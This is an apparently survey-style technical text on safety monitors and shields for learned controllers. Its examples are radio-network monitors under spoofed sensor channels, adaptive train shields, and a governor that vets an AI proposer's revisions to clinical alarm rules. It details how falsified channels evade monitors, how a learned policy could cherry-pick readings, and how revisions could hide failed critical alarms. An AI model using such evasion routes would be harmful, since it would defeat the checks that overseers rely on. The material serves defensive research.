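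Some proposals use a trained detector to catch false reports. According to Al-Eryani, the detector in *KPI Poisoning* caught between 62% and 99% of attacks, depending on how much the attacker inflated the values. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) runs such a detector as an application on the controller. These detectors can work when false reports look different from true ones, and the theorem covers the cases where they do not.

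The attack works only if the learned application can push the network in the hidden direction *z*. On the ring, this took at least three actuators, so a network can fail the 2*q* condition and still not be vulnerable to this attack. The attacker also needs an accurate model of the network. With a 1% error in the model, traces of the attack leaked onto honest channels, and the monitor could detect them in 92% of random trials. With a 0.5% error, it could detect them in 76%.

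### Acting on every state that fits the readings

The theorem applies to monitors that wait until the state has left the trigger set. Al-Eryani also considers a more cautious monitor, which computes every state that could explain the readings with at most *q* false channels. It hands over control if any of these candidates lies outside the trigger set. In the four-sensor example, it hands over because one candidate, 1.3, lies outside the set. The true state is always among the candidates, so this monitor cannot miss a danger, even where the 2*q* condition fails.

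The cautious monitor reduces availability because it also hands over when the deviation really is 0.2 and the attacker has made two sensors show 1.3. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) also points out that safety alone is easy to achieve, since a decision module can reject every new command. The 2*q* condition allows the monitor to ensure safety without interrupting a network that is working normally.

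Al-Eryani ran the same attack against five monitors on the six-cell ring, with two false channels where the network tolerates one:

| When the monitor hands over | Largest deviation (limit: 1) | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| When the candidate that the attacker prefers leaves the trigger set | 52.9 | Never |
| When a least-squares estimate from all channels leaves it | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| When the candidates disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
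| When any candidate leaves the trigger set | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| The same, using out-of-date candidates | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The first monitor's estimate was 65 times too low when the load crossed the limit at step 16, but that monitor is a worst case. Al-Eryani describes the least-squares monitor as current practice. It kept the network safe in this run, but it isn't guaranteed to do so against another attack. The last row shows that the monitor acts too late unless it projects the candidates forward to the present. It needs several successive readings to work out a state, so its result describes the network as it was some steps earlier.

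Even with the cautious monitor, an attacker who can drive the load to the edge of the trigger set can force the backup on at will, and the operator then loses whatever the learned application was saving. The safety guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls at most *q* channels. If the attacker controls more, the true state may not be among the candidates. Al-Eryani's program tries every combination of false channels, which takes too long for a controller that must react within a second. Checking in advance whether a network meets the 2*q* condition is easier, and a faster method did so for 500 cells in about three minutes.

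Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, had already built a safety filter that accounts for every state consistent with the readings. They simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, three of which gave false readings. Four starting states were consistent with the readings, and the filter chose, from the commands safe for all four, the one closest to the requested command. The vehicle stayed within its limits. Their condition for a safe set to withstand every attack amounts to the same requirement that Al-Eryani, who does not cite them, places on *H*. Al-Eryani adds a proof that this requirement is necessary for a monitor of the waiting kind.

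Tan and colleagues' filter needs a single command that is safe for every candidate, and such a command may not exist. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the filter to nonlinear systems. It finds that when the sensors meet only a weaker condition, safety holds if such a command always exists, which is hard to check in advance. The radio network's backup could face the same difficulty if it relies on the same falsified readings, but Al-Eryani's theorem assumes that the backup can recover from any state in a designated set.

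### Channels that the attacker cannot write to

Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones. Others, such as the share of radio capacity in use, come from counters inside the base station, which a phone's owner cannot forge. If the attacker can falsify only phone-based channels, the 2*q* condition has to hold only for removals from that group. If the base station's counters alone determine the state, the monitor can recover it even when every phone-based channel is false.

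On the ring with six phone-based channels, adding a third trusted counter raised the number of false channels the network could tolerate from one to all six. Two counters in adjacent cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring, and a search for the smallest sufficient set chose an adjacent pair. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this result, so operators should calculate the positions for their own network.

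Phone owners can still influence a trusted counter by generating real traffic. In a separate simulation, the attacker's phones added load to one cell in this way. The system stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor had accurate readings and switched correctly in both cases, but at the higher load the backup lacked the capacity to return the cell to a safe state.

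A monitor that reads only messages from AI agents has no trusted channel. One proposal for governing learned agents in mobile networks gives each agent a trust score based on how well its reports match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani tested such a score with five agents, all of which honestly reported what they had inferred from falsified channels. The load passed the limit at step 16 and reached 35.1, but no agent's score fell below 0.48. When one agent was simply wrong, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. The method can catch an agent that disagrees with the others, but the falsified channels had misled all five consistently.

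### Random noise compared with attack

Noise makes the candidates spread out even when the 2*q* condition holds. Let *v* be the largest total noise over the observation period, and let *γ* measure how strongly a safety-relevant difference shows on the channels left after the removal of any 2*q*. Two candidates can then differ by at most

*D* = 2*v*/*γ*.

In Al-Eryani's example, the learned application may run up to a deviation of 0.20 and the monitor hands over at 0.30, so *D* must not exceed 0.10. With *γ* at 0.913, noise of 0.03 gives a spread of 0.066, which is within this limit. Noise of 0.1 gives a spread of 0.219, which exceeds it, so the monitor may interrupt a network that is working normally. The monitor still does not miss a danger as long as the noise stays below the assumed maximum.

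Small errors in the engineers' own model can be more misleading. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network, with an error of about 0.14%. An exact test on the fitted model gave three as the number of tolerable false channels, but the correct number was one. The error had made some hidden differences visible, though far too faintly for a monitor to use. The test gave the right answer again when it ignored values of *γ* below 0.001.

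In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) measured how random noise affects a different kind of monitor. Their system supervises a classifier that looks for tumours in tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, as the images switch from one hospital to another. The classifier can adapt and retrain, but its error rate should stay below a fixed limit of 20%. Statistical signals show when the images have changed and help the controller choose a response. Separately, the controller requests correct labels for a random sample of recent images and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the error rate, called a *risk certificate*. If the bound is above 20%, the controller passes images to a fallback such as human review and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model.

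Without the certificate, the error rate exceeded the limit at 7 time steps, and the operating cost was 18.7 units. With the certificate, there were no violations, and the operating cost was 24.6 units. The researchers then added random noise to the statistical signals. As the noise level rose from 0 to 0.75, the operating cost rose from 24.6 to 27.3 units, violations from 0 to 2, and the rate of unnecessary interventions from 10% to 18%.

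This decline is gradual, whereas in the radio network one false channel too many let the load reach 52.9 times the limit under the worst monitor. Part of the reason is that random errors are not coordinated to imitate a safe state. Another is that Lamaakal and colleagues added noise only to the drift signals and left the labels correct, which is comparable to leaving the trusted counters alone. Their guarantee requires choosing the images to label uniformly at random. An attacker who could steer that choice towards easy images, or falsify the labels, could make a failing classifier look safe. Where fully random sampling is impractical, the researchers suggest reserving a small share of the label requests for random sampling.

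## Train control: a specification language in which learning can tighten estimates but not move the limit

The drone in the earlier example could fly to within 1.4 m of a wall because its engineers knew how hard it could brake. A train's braking varies with the gradient and the state of its equipment. If engineers must set a single braking figure in advance, they choose a pessimistic one, and the train slows down far earlier than it needs to. The train could measure its own braking as it runs, but the safety check would then depend on learned numbers.

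*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification language for checks of this kind. A *shield* is an enforcement layer that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, much as a backup controller does. The paper's *adaptive shield* permits more commands as measurements accumulate, while the point where the train must stop stays fixed.

### A train that must stop before point *e*

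Railway signalling permits a train to run as far as a point *e*, called the end of its movement authority. The train has position *x* and speed *v*, and the protected bound is *x* ≤ *e*. At least once every *T* seconds, the driver chooses between accelerating at rate *A* and braking at rate *B*.

*Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for proving statements about systems that combine step-by-step software with continuous motion. In this logic the train consists of two small programs:

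```
Ctrl  = (a := −B)  ∪  (?room ; a := A)
Plant = t := 0 ; { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T, v ≥ 0 }
```

The sign ∪ means that either side may run, and `?room` lets the right-hand side continue only if the condition *room* is true. `Plant` moves the train according to the laws of motion for up to *T* seconds. The condition *room* is

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

It adds the distance the train covers while accelerating for one cycle to the distance it then needs to stop. The statement to prove is

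Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)\*] *x* ≤ *e*.

The star means the two programs repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean *x* ≤ *e* holds after every possible run. If the train starts with enough room to stop (Init), it never passes *e*, whichever permitted option the driver picks in each cycle. The proof uses the invariant *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*, which means the train can still stop by *e* if it brakes now.

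The driver can therefore be a neural network, as in the Simplex architecture. Software can derive both the monitor and the braking fallback from `Ctrl`. Earlier work had already done this for learned controllers, and Feng and colleagues add learned estimates.

### How learning shortens the distance

In the second version of the train, the driver commands an acceleration *u* anywhere between −*B* and *A*, and the train actually accelerates at *θu* + *φ*. The factor *θ* describes how strongly the train responds, and *φ* is a constant push. Nobody knows either value exactly, so the shield keeps a lower and an upper estimate of *θ* and an upper estimate of *φ*. It uses them to calculate the worst case, which is the strongest possible acceleration during the next cycle followed by the weakest possible braking.

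Take a train at 10 m/s with *A* = *B* = 1 m/s² and *T* = 1 s. Suppose that at first the shield knows only that *θ* lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and that *φ* is at most 0.2. Full acceleration might then be as much as 1.4 m/s², and full braking as little as 0.6 m/s². The train needs

10 + 0.7 + 11.4²/(2 × 0.6) ≈ 119 m.

Measurements then narrow the estimates:

| What the shield knows | Strongest acceleration | Weakest braking | Room needed for full acceleration |
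|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* from 0.8 to 1.2, *φ* up to 0.2 | 1.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 119 m |
| *θ* from 0.95 to 1.05, *φ* up to 0.05 | 1.1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 79 m |
| *θ* = 1 and *φ* = 0 exactly | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 71 m |

If *e* is at the 5,000 m mark, a train at this speed may accelerate fully up to about 4,881 m before learning and about 4,921 m afterwards. In both cases it must stop by 5,000 m.

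### Which parts may mention which numbers

A specification in this language has separate sections, with rules for which kinds of quantity each may contain. *Unknowns* are the true values, such as *θ*. *Estimates*, which Feng and colleagues call bound parameters, are the shield's current upper and lower bounds on those values.

| Section | Unknowns | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | Yes | No |
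| Controller | No | Yes |
| Physical model | Yes | No |
| Invariant | Yes | Only those that hold everywhere |

The safety condition may not refer to estimates, because what counts as safe must not change with what the train has learned. Otherwise someone could write the condition as "the train stops within its estimated braking distance", and a wrong estimate could make an unsafe stop count as safe. The condition may still refer to unknowns. In one of the case studies, a robot must cross a river by a bridge whose position it doesn't know. Its safety condition refers to the bridge's actual position, so the robot violates the condition if it drives into the water, however confident its estimate was.

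The controller's tests can use estimates but not unknown values, because the shield has to evaluate those tests while the train runs. The physical model can refer to the unknown values but leaves out estimates, because rails and brakes behave the same way whatever the software estimates.

The invariant may contain estimates, but only if tightening them makes it more permissive. At 10 m/s the train needs 83 m to stop under the first set of estimates in the table and 56 m under the second. A train with 60 m left to stop is safe under the second set. If new information could bring back the first set, the shield could no longer show that any command was safe for that train. To prevent this, the shield replaces an estimate only when the new value is tighter, and the author must prove that a tighter value never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

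Under these rules, the learned component supplies only a command *u*, which the monitor checks, and some advice on how to process measurements. Like the tuner in the typed water heater, it has no output for returning a new limit.

A controller may assign new values to variables that describe the current state but not to declared constants, so the person writing the specification has to declare the limit *e* a constant. The printed example leaves *e* out of its list of constants, which makes it a state variable under the language's rule. It stays fixed only because neither program assigns to it. If someone added `e := e + 100` to the controller, the proof that the train stays short of *e* would still succeed, with *e* moving ahead of the train. Only a comparison with the real signalling would reveal the mistake.

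### What the author has to prove

The rules about sections cannot catch a wrong formula. For this, the compiler generates *proof obligations*, statements that the author must prove before relying on the shield:

- The invariant implies the safety condition.
- One cycle of controller and motion preserves the invariant.
- Whenever the invariant holds, the controller permits at least one command.
- Tighter estimates only make the invariant more permissive.
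- Every inference step produces a correct estimate.

The train with unknown *θ* shows why the second obligation is necessary. Its printed test uses the upper estimate of *θ* for every command, which is the worst case for acceleration but not for braking, where the danger is a weak response. Suppose the first set of estimates applies, 84 m remain, and the driver commands gentle braking at −0.65 m/s². With the upper estimate, the train would slow at 0.58 m/s², so the command passes the test. If *θ* is really 0.8 and *φ* is 0.2, the train slows at only 0.32 m/s² and overshoots *e* by about 4 m even if it then brakes fully. An attempt to prove that each cycle preserves the invariant would fail here. Feng and colleagues use this example to introduce the language, and it is not one of the four case studies for which they proved every obligation.

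Those four produced 32 proof obligations. The proof assistant KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Slopes that change along the track

The third version of the train runs on a hilly line, which a single pair of numbers cannot describe. The gradient adds an unknown amount *f*(*x*) to the acceleration at position *x*. Engineers know only that *f* never exceeds some value *F* and changes by at most *k* per metre.

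Take a train at 30 m/s with brakes of 4 m/s², *F* = 3 m/s² and *k* = 0.0025 per second squared, as in the first case study. If the shield uses only *F*, it can assume only 1 m/s² of braking and must allow 450 m to stop. Suppose measurements show *f* to be at most 0.5 at the train's present position. Over the next 450 m it can rise by at most 0.0025 × 450 ≈ 1.1, to about 1.6. The brakes will therefore achieve at least about 2.4 m/s² throughout, and the train can stop in about 189 m.

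An estimate of this kind is *local*, meaning that it is valid only at the train's position at that moment. The invariant may not include it, because the invariant has to stay true while the train moves. The controller copies the estimate into an ordinary variable *y*, and the physical model raises *y* at the rate *kv*. Since *f* cannot rise faster than that, *y* stays above *f* until the next cycle. Adding *k*|*x* − *x*ᵢ| to an old upper estimate from position *x*ᵢ also gives a correct upper estimate at *x*.

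### Turning noisy readings into estimates

Each sensor reading *ω*ᵢ differs from the true *f*(*x*ᵢ) by a random error *η*ᵢ. For the slope, the author has to prove only an ordinary inequality:

*f*(*x*) ≤ *ω*ᵢ + *k*|*x* − *x*ᵢ| + *η*ᵢ.

The language handles the probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the shield accepts a chance *ε* of being wrong, it can average several readings with weights *λ*ᵢ that sum to one. The new estimate is

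Σ *λ*ᵢ(*ω*ᵢ + *k*|*x* − *x*ᵢ|) + *σz* √(Σ *λ*ᵢ²),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability *ε*. For *ε* = 10⁻⁸, *z* is about 5.6.

The two terms are smallest at different weights. With a poor sensor (*σ* = 1 m/s²), a single reading needs a margin of 5.6 m/s², which is useless when *F* is 2.5. An average of 100 readings needs only 0.56. With a good sensor (*σ* = 0.001 m/s²), one reading is enough, but on an irregular track *f* can change by 0.06 m/s² in the 30 m that the train covers in a second, so using each reading at once is better than waiting for more.

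Every statistical step uses up part of an *error budget* that the designers set at the start. The shield skips any step whose tolerance *ε* exceeds what remains. The main theorem is that a train that starts safe stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the tolerances used, and if all the estimates are right, the proof in differential dynamic logic applies. Once the budget is used up, the estimates stop improving, but the train can keep running indefinitely with the ones it has.

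A learned *inference policy* decides when to use the budget and how to weight the readings. A bad policy wastes the budget and leaves the train slower than necessary, but cannot make it less safe than the theorem allows. This guarantee depends on two restrictions. First, the policy has access to where and when readings are available, but not to their values. Otherwise it could collect 100 readings from the poor sensor and keep the lowest, which would typically be about 2.5 m/s² too low. Second, each reading may be used in only one cycle. The policy receives the estimates that result from earlier readings, so if it could reuse those readings, it could indirectly select favourable ones.

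### Four simulated case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the language in four simulations, with three training runs for each setting. They compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield. The learned agents in all three groups received the same estimates, but the fixed shield did not use them. The scores below are average rewards at the end of training, and the crashes are averages per training run:

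| Case study | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, good sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, poor sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

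Neither shield let a single crash through, in training or in testing.

In the first study, a train starts 1,000 m from a station at 30 m/s and has to stop in the last 100 m before it. The track is the same every time, so the train can keep improving one set of estimates. Its sensor errors are uniformly rather than normally distributed, between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², so the shield needs a general inequality to calculate its margins. With Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the standard deviation, the train scored 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield. At a tolerance of one in ten million, this inequality adds a margin of over 100 m/s² even to an average of 20 readings. The train scored 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality, which also uses the errors' maximum size.

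The second study changes the track in every episode and lets the train learn its own inference policy. It compares the learned policy with two simple fixed ones, which process readings either at every step or in batches every 20 steps. With the good sensor and irregular tracks, the every-step policy scored 9.6 and the batch policy 8.5. With the poor sensor and smooth tracks, they scored 6.4 and 8.7. The learned policy scored 9.1 in both settings, so it adjusted to the conditions but fell slightly short of the every-step policy with the good sensor.

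The robot in the third study has to find a bridge at night. Its lamp uses energy and reveals the bridge only within 5 m, and readings are more accurate close to the river. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp, follow the bank until it detected the bridge, and then use part of its budget to cross. With the fixed shield, it could never become certain enough to cross. Its score was −5.0, the penalty for 50 steps with the lamp off and without crossing.

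In the fourth study, an aircraft is 40 seconds from meeting another and must pass well above or below it. The other pilot may be following the same collision-avoidance rules or may do anything. If the aircraft can establish that the other one is following the rules, it can make a gentler manoeuvre. It has two pieces of evidence, a radio call and an analysis of the other aircraft's path, and each wrongly indicates compliance once in 10,000 times. The allowed error rate is one in ten million per encounter, so one piece of evidence is not enough. Together they have an error rate of one in a hundred million, which is within the limit, but only if they fail independently.

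This study also gives inconsistent values for its protected bound, 500 m of vertical separation in one place and 200 m in another. The proof is valid for either value because it uses a symbol for the separation.

The aircraft trained on about 10,000 encounters, far too few to test a failure rate of one in ten million, so the absence of crashes does little to confirm that rate. A separate experiment with larger failure budgets is more informative. When the researchers allowed a 10% chance of failure per episode on the varied tracks with the poor sensor, the train crashed 124 times on average during training, while the theorem permitted at least 400 crashes over that many episodes. At a budget of 0.1% per episode the average fell to 0.3, and at the three smaller budgets there were no crashes. In the aircraft study, raising the budget to 10% lifted the score from 6.6 to 10.1 without a collision.

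### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem applies only if the real train moves as the physical model describes and the sensor errors have the stated distribution. A sensor that always reads 1 m/s² too low violates the second condition. If the true value of *f* is 0.8 and the poor sensor's readings average −0.2, then after 100 readings the shield would set its upper estimate at about 0.36, well below the true value. More readings would lower the estimate further, because averaging shrinks the margin but doesn't remove the offset. An attacker who falsified the readings, as in the radio network, could cause the same error.

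Another drawback is that estimates can only tighten, which suits *θ* and *φ* only while they are constant. If the brakes wear or rain makes the rails slippery, the shield cannot loosen an estimate that was correct when the train made it. Designers who expect such changes would have to include them in the physical model, as the slope example does for position.

The proofs are about exact real numbers and an idealised controller, but Feng and colleagues' shield is a Python program, and nobody has proved that it does what the specification requires. The shield adds between 2% and 14% to training time.

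*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how to carry a proof in differential dynamic logic down to machine code, for models without learned estimates. The tool replaces each real number with an interval between two machine integers. If the intervals are too wide to settle whether a command is safe, the program treats the command as unsafe and uses the fallback. A verified compiler then translates the program. The compiled program also checks at every cycle whether the measured motion fits the physical model. If it does not, the program stops and reports a violation. The proof does not cover any recovery after that.

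The researchers tried this on a small wheeled robot that started 75 cm from an obstacle. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up to 25 cm/s near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm away from it and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. They also generated code for a train controller but reported hardware tests only for the robot.

Even here, the trusted computing base includes the sensor and motor drivers, an arithmetic solver and the core of two proof assistants. Like SOTER's theorem, the proof by Bohrer and colleagues assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the enforcement layer's memory. An adaptive shield would also need verified code for its statistical steps, which *VeriPhy* does not supply.

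### Other shields that adapt

Writing a specification and proving its obligations takes specialised skill. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes the shield from a learned model in which the probabilities of events are uncertain. With high confidence, the shield keeps the system safe during and after learning. It also permits every policy that is safe under the learned model, so it becomes less restrictive as the model improves. Feng and colleagues object that automated methods of this general kind have to divide continuous motion into discrete steps, which often loses significant precision.

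Researchers have also begun testing on hardware. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) had a real Turtlebot 2 robot learn with little human intervention, using a safety filter that adapts to differences between the model and the robot.

In all of these designs, the estimates or the model change but the safety requirement does not. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) lets the requirement change as well, for example when a robot discovers new obstacles. The designers fix the set of possible requirements in advance, and the shield adjusts to whichever one applies without being recomputed from scratch.

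## Clinical alarms: an AI that may rewrite part of a monitoring rule

On the hilly railway line, software could improve its estimates of the slope, but the safety condition stayed fixed. Sometimes the rule itself needs to change. For example, a hospital might require nurses to respond to an alarm within a set time, but that limit may no longer suit the ward if staffing or equipment changes.

In a framework published in September 2026, the adaptive component is an AI program, called the *proposer*, that can propose new versions of a monitoring rule while the old version is in force. An enforcement layer, called the *governor*, decides whether a proposal takes effect. In the framework's hospital example, the rule measures how well staff respond to alarms. It does not treat patients or silence alarms, so a bad revision would cause harm indirectly, by counting late or missing responses as acceptable.

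### A rule with protected and adaptive parts

A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and sounds an alarm when the level falls too low. A rule for these alarms might read: after at least 90% of alarms, staff must record an intervention between 1 and 3 time steps later. The rule has a trigger (the alarm), a response (the recorded intervention), a time window from *a* to *b*, and a minimum success rate *λ*. The designers split the trigger and the response into protected and adaptive parts:

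trigger = protected trigger **or** adaptive trigger

response = protected response **and** adaptive response

In the hospital example, the protected trigger covers alarms that the clinical protocol classes as critical, and the adaptive trigger covers all the others. The protected response is the recorded intervention, and the adaptive response is empty at first.

The rule joins its two triggers with "or" because "and" would let the proposer choose an adaptive trigger that never occurs, and the rule would then cover no alarms. With "or", the same choice removes only the routine alarms. The rule joins the response requirements with "and" because "or" would let the proposer add "the alarm stops by itself", and a critical alarm that nobody attended to would then count as a success. With "and", the proposer can only add requirements, such as a second oxygen reading.

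The governor evaluates only revisions that leave both protected parts unchanged, alter at most one adaptive part, and keep *λ*, *a* and *b* within an admissible envelope that the designers fixed before deployment. These numbers can rise or fall within the envelope, so a revision may loosen the rule as well as tighten it.

Medical regulation has a comparable arrangement. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers of AI-enabled devices can describe the modifications they plan and how they will validate them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new submission for each.

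### The protected-envelope theorem

Take any finite series of revisions that each meet the governor's conditions. The theorem states that, for every version in the series:

- the protected trigger and protected response are the original ones;
- every event that matches the protected trigger also triggers the full rule;
- every response that satisfies the full rule also satisfies the protected response;
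- *λ*, *a* and *b* lie inside the envelope.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the typed water heater. The first version has these properties, and each permitted revision copies the protected parts and stays in the envelope. The second and third properties follow from the "or" and the "and". No step depends on how the proposer chose its revision, so the theorem holds whether the proposer is a well-trained model, a random number generator, or a hostile program.

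This applies type-level enforcement to a rule. Like the typed water heater, it fails if the adaptive component can write directly to what it should only read. The theorem also allows more change than "protected" might suggest. The deadline is one of the adjustable numbers, so a revision can give staff 8 time steps to respond to a critical alarm instead of 3 if the envelope permits it.

### Alarms still pending when the rule changes

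If the rule changes after an alarm sounds but before anyone has responded, the framework still evaluates the alarm under the version in force when it sounded. Under this policy, called *origin-version semantics*, later revisions cannot turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

In one example, the old rule requires response *v* exactly one step after the alarm, and the new rule requires response *w* instead. An alarm sounds at time 0, and at time 1 staff do *v* but not *w*. Under origin-version semantics this is a success. If the monitor instead used whichever version was active at time 1, the same response would succeed if the old rule was still in force and fail if the new one had just replaced it. A rule's measured success rate would then depend on the timing of revisions as well as on the staff, making it a poor basis for deciding on further revisions.

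*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite choice for a network of body sensors. In its example, a central hub requests readings, a thermometer must reply within 2 seconds, and a pulse sensor must reply within the next 2. When a person changes the rule, the monitor keeps its place in this sequence. If someone adds a glucose sensor after the thermometer has replied, the monitor keeps a record of that reply and also waits for the glucose reading. Restarting the monitor would lose the reply and wrongly require another.

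The drawback is that a new deadline applies to requests already under way. If 1.5 seconds have passed when the limit drops from 2 seconds to 1, the monitor immediately reports a violation. Carwehl and colleagues wanted new requirements to take effect immediately, which makes sense for a patient who is getting worse. But the governor has to count past results fairly, so the standard cannot change after the alarm.

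### Testing a revision on new alarms

The proposer may have picked a revision because it happened to do well on recent alarms. The governor therefore tests it only on alarms that sound after it has selected the revision. The process runs as follows:

1. A detector compares the active rule's success rate in two recent periods. If the rate has dropped by more than a set margin, the governor may consider a proposal.
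2. The proposer suggests revisions. The governor discards any that break its conditions and selects one.
3. The governor records how the selected revision would have judged each new alarm, while the old rule stays in force.
4. The revision takes effect once the evidence is strong enough.

To measure the evidence, the governor calculates a lower bound on the success rate. If a share *p̂* of *q* completed alarms succeeded, the bound is

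*L* = *p̂* − √( ln(π²*q*² / 6*δ*) / 2*q* ),

where *δ* is the permitted chance of error. With *δ* at 1.25% and a measured success rate of 98%, the bound is 88.3% after 1,000 alarms and 90.9% after 2,000. A revision that must reach 90% would fail at the first count and pass at the second. The formula is valid for every *q* at once, so the governor can check after each alarm without raising the risk of error.

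A simulation with 1,000 runs tested this on revisions with a true success rate of 89.9%, just short of the required 90%. Following the proposer's choice without a test accepted all of them. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after each alarm as if it were the only test, accepted 190, and the governor's bound accepted none. However, the bound is slow. For revisions with a true rate of 98%, it needed a median of 1,461 alarms, compared with 240 for an exact test that also allowed for repeated checking. Unlike the governor's bound, the exact test assumes that alarms are independent and equally likely to succeed.

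### Critical failures hidden by routine successes

A revision can keep the protected text, pass this test and still fail every critical alarm. Let *w* be the share of alarms that are critical, *p*_core their success rate, and *p*_other the success rate of the rest. The overall rate is the weighted average

*p* = *w* · *p*_core + (1 − *w*) · *p*_other.

If every routine alarm succeeds, *p*_other is 1, and this becomes

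*p* = 1 − *w* + *w* · *p*_core.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 alarms are critical, and staff miss all 10 but respond to the other 990. The overall success rate is 99%, the same as if staff had responded to 99% of critical alarms and 99% of the rest. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether critical patients are getting help. The framework's term for this is *masked-core failure*.

Rearranging the formula shows how bad the critical cases can be before the overall test notices. The overall rate exceeds *λ* whenever

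*p*_core > 1 − (1 − *λ*)/*w*.

With *λ* at 90% and 20% of alarms critical, any critical success rate above 50% is enough for the revision to pass. If fewer than 10% of alarms are critical, it can pass with no critical successes.

The remedy is *core-conditional certification*. The governor calculates a second lower bound from the critical alarms alone, and both bounds must reach their required rates. The designers set the required rate for critical alarms, and the proposer cannot lower it.

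### Simulated revisions and a simulated ward

The researchers compared the overall test with this joint test. Their proposer was a simple statistical model, trained on 4,000 artificial tasks and then frozen. It predicted overall success and never received the success rate on critical cases, so any failures it hid were a by-product of optimising overall success.

In the first experiment, every critical response failed and every routine one succeeded. The required rate was 90% for both groups, and the researchers ran 200 simulations for each share of critical cases:

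| Critical share | Wrongly activated, overall test | Wrongly activated, joint test | Median event at activation, overall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 3,305 |
| 3% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 5,795 |
| 5% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 12,329 |
| 7% | 167 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 36,158 |

The other 33 runs at 7% ended before there was enough evidence for the overall test to pass the revision. The zeros for the joint test follow from the set-up, because a group with no successes always has a lower bound of zero.

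The results were more mixed in a second set of runs, in which 20% of cases were critical. The overall test activated revisions with critical success rates of 80% and 88% in all 100 runs at each rate, while the joint test activated none of them. But the joint test also rejected the revision in all 100 runs at 92%, even though that rate met the requirement. By the formula, proving that a 92% rate exceeds 90% takes roughly 32,000 critical cases, more than the runs contained. At 95%, the joint test activated the revision in every run, after a median of 4,177 critical cases.

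In the next simulations, the proposer could revise the rule repeatedly as the critical success rate fell from 99% to 97%, 80% and finally 55%. Under the overall test, 27 of 100 simulated histories included a revision that took effect while the critical rate was below 90%, compared with none under the joint test. Fewer revisions also passed the joint test, an average of 2.68 per history compared with 4.82 for the overall test.

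The hospital example used 30,000 simulated oxygen alarms, of which about 10% were critical. The researchers chose the success rates to resemble a realistic workflow rather than estimating them from patient data. The proposer suggested extending the deadline from 3 time steps to 8. Under the longer deadline, 95.3% of all alarms succeeded, but only 60.8% of critical ones did. The overall test accepted the revision after 3,321 alarms, while the joint test never accepted it. The proposer also suggested dropping the recorded intervention, but the governor rejected that revision before testing because it changed a protected part.

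Refusing the longer deadline would not have helped the critical patients. Any response that meets a 3-step deadline also meets an 8-step one, so at most 60.8% of critical alarms succeeded under the old rule too. The refusal only stops the ward from adopting a looser standard based on its routine alarms, and someone still has to notice the failed critical alarms and fix the problem.

### An error budget for the life of the system

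Like the train's shield, the governor has a fixed error budget, which here covers all revisions. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first revision may use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later one half as much as the one before. The governor divides each revision's share between the overall test and the critical one.

The *lifetime error bound* covers every revision that ever takes effect. With probability at least 95%, none of them had an average chance of success below the required rate on the alarms used to test it, either overall or on critical cases. Like the protected-envelope theorem, this holds for any proposer, provided the governor fixes the revision and its share of the budget before it receives the test results.

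The halving only modestly increases the number of critical alarms a revision needs to pass. If every critical response succeeds and the required rate is 90%, the first revision needs 928 alarms and the tenth needs about 1,270.

A more serious restriction is that the governor may test only one revision for each active version. If that revision never passes, the rule stays as it is indefinitely. In the hospital example, the failed 8-step proposal would block every later proposal, even a better one. According to the paper, allowing further attempts would require dividing the budget among them.

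### How many alarms a ward would need

The figure of 928 critical alarms is a best case that assumes no failures. If 1% of alarms are critical, the governor must observe an average of 928 / 0.01 = 92,800 alarms to collect that many critical ones. At a critical success rate of 95%, the 4,177 cases from the simulation would correspond to more than 400,000 alarms.

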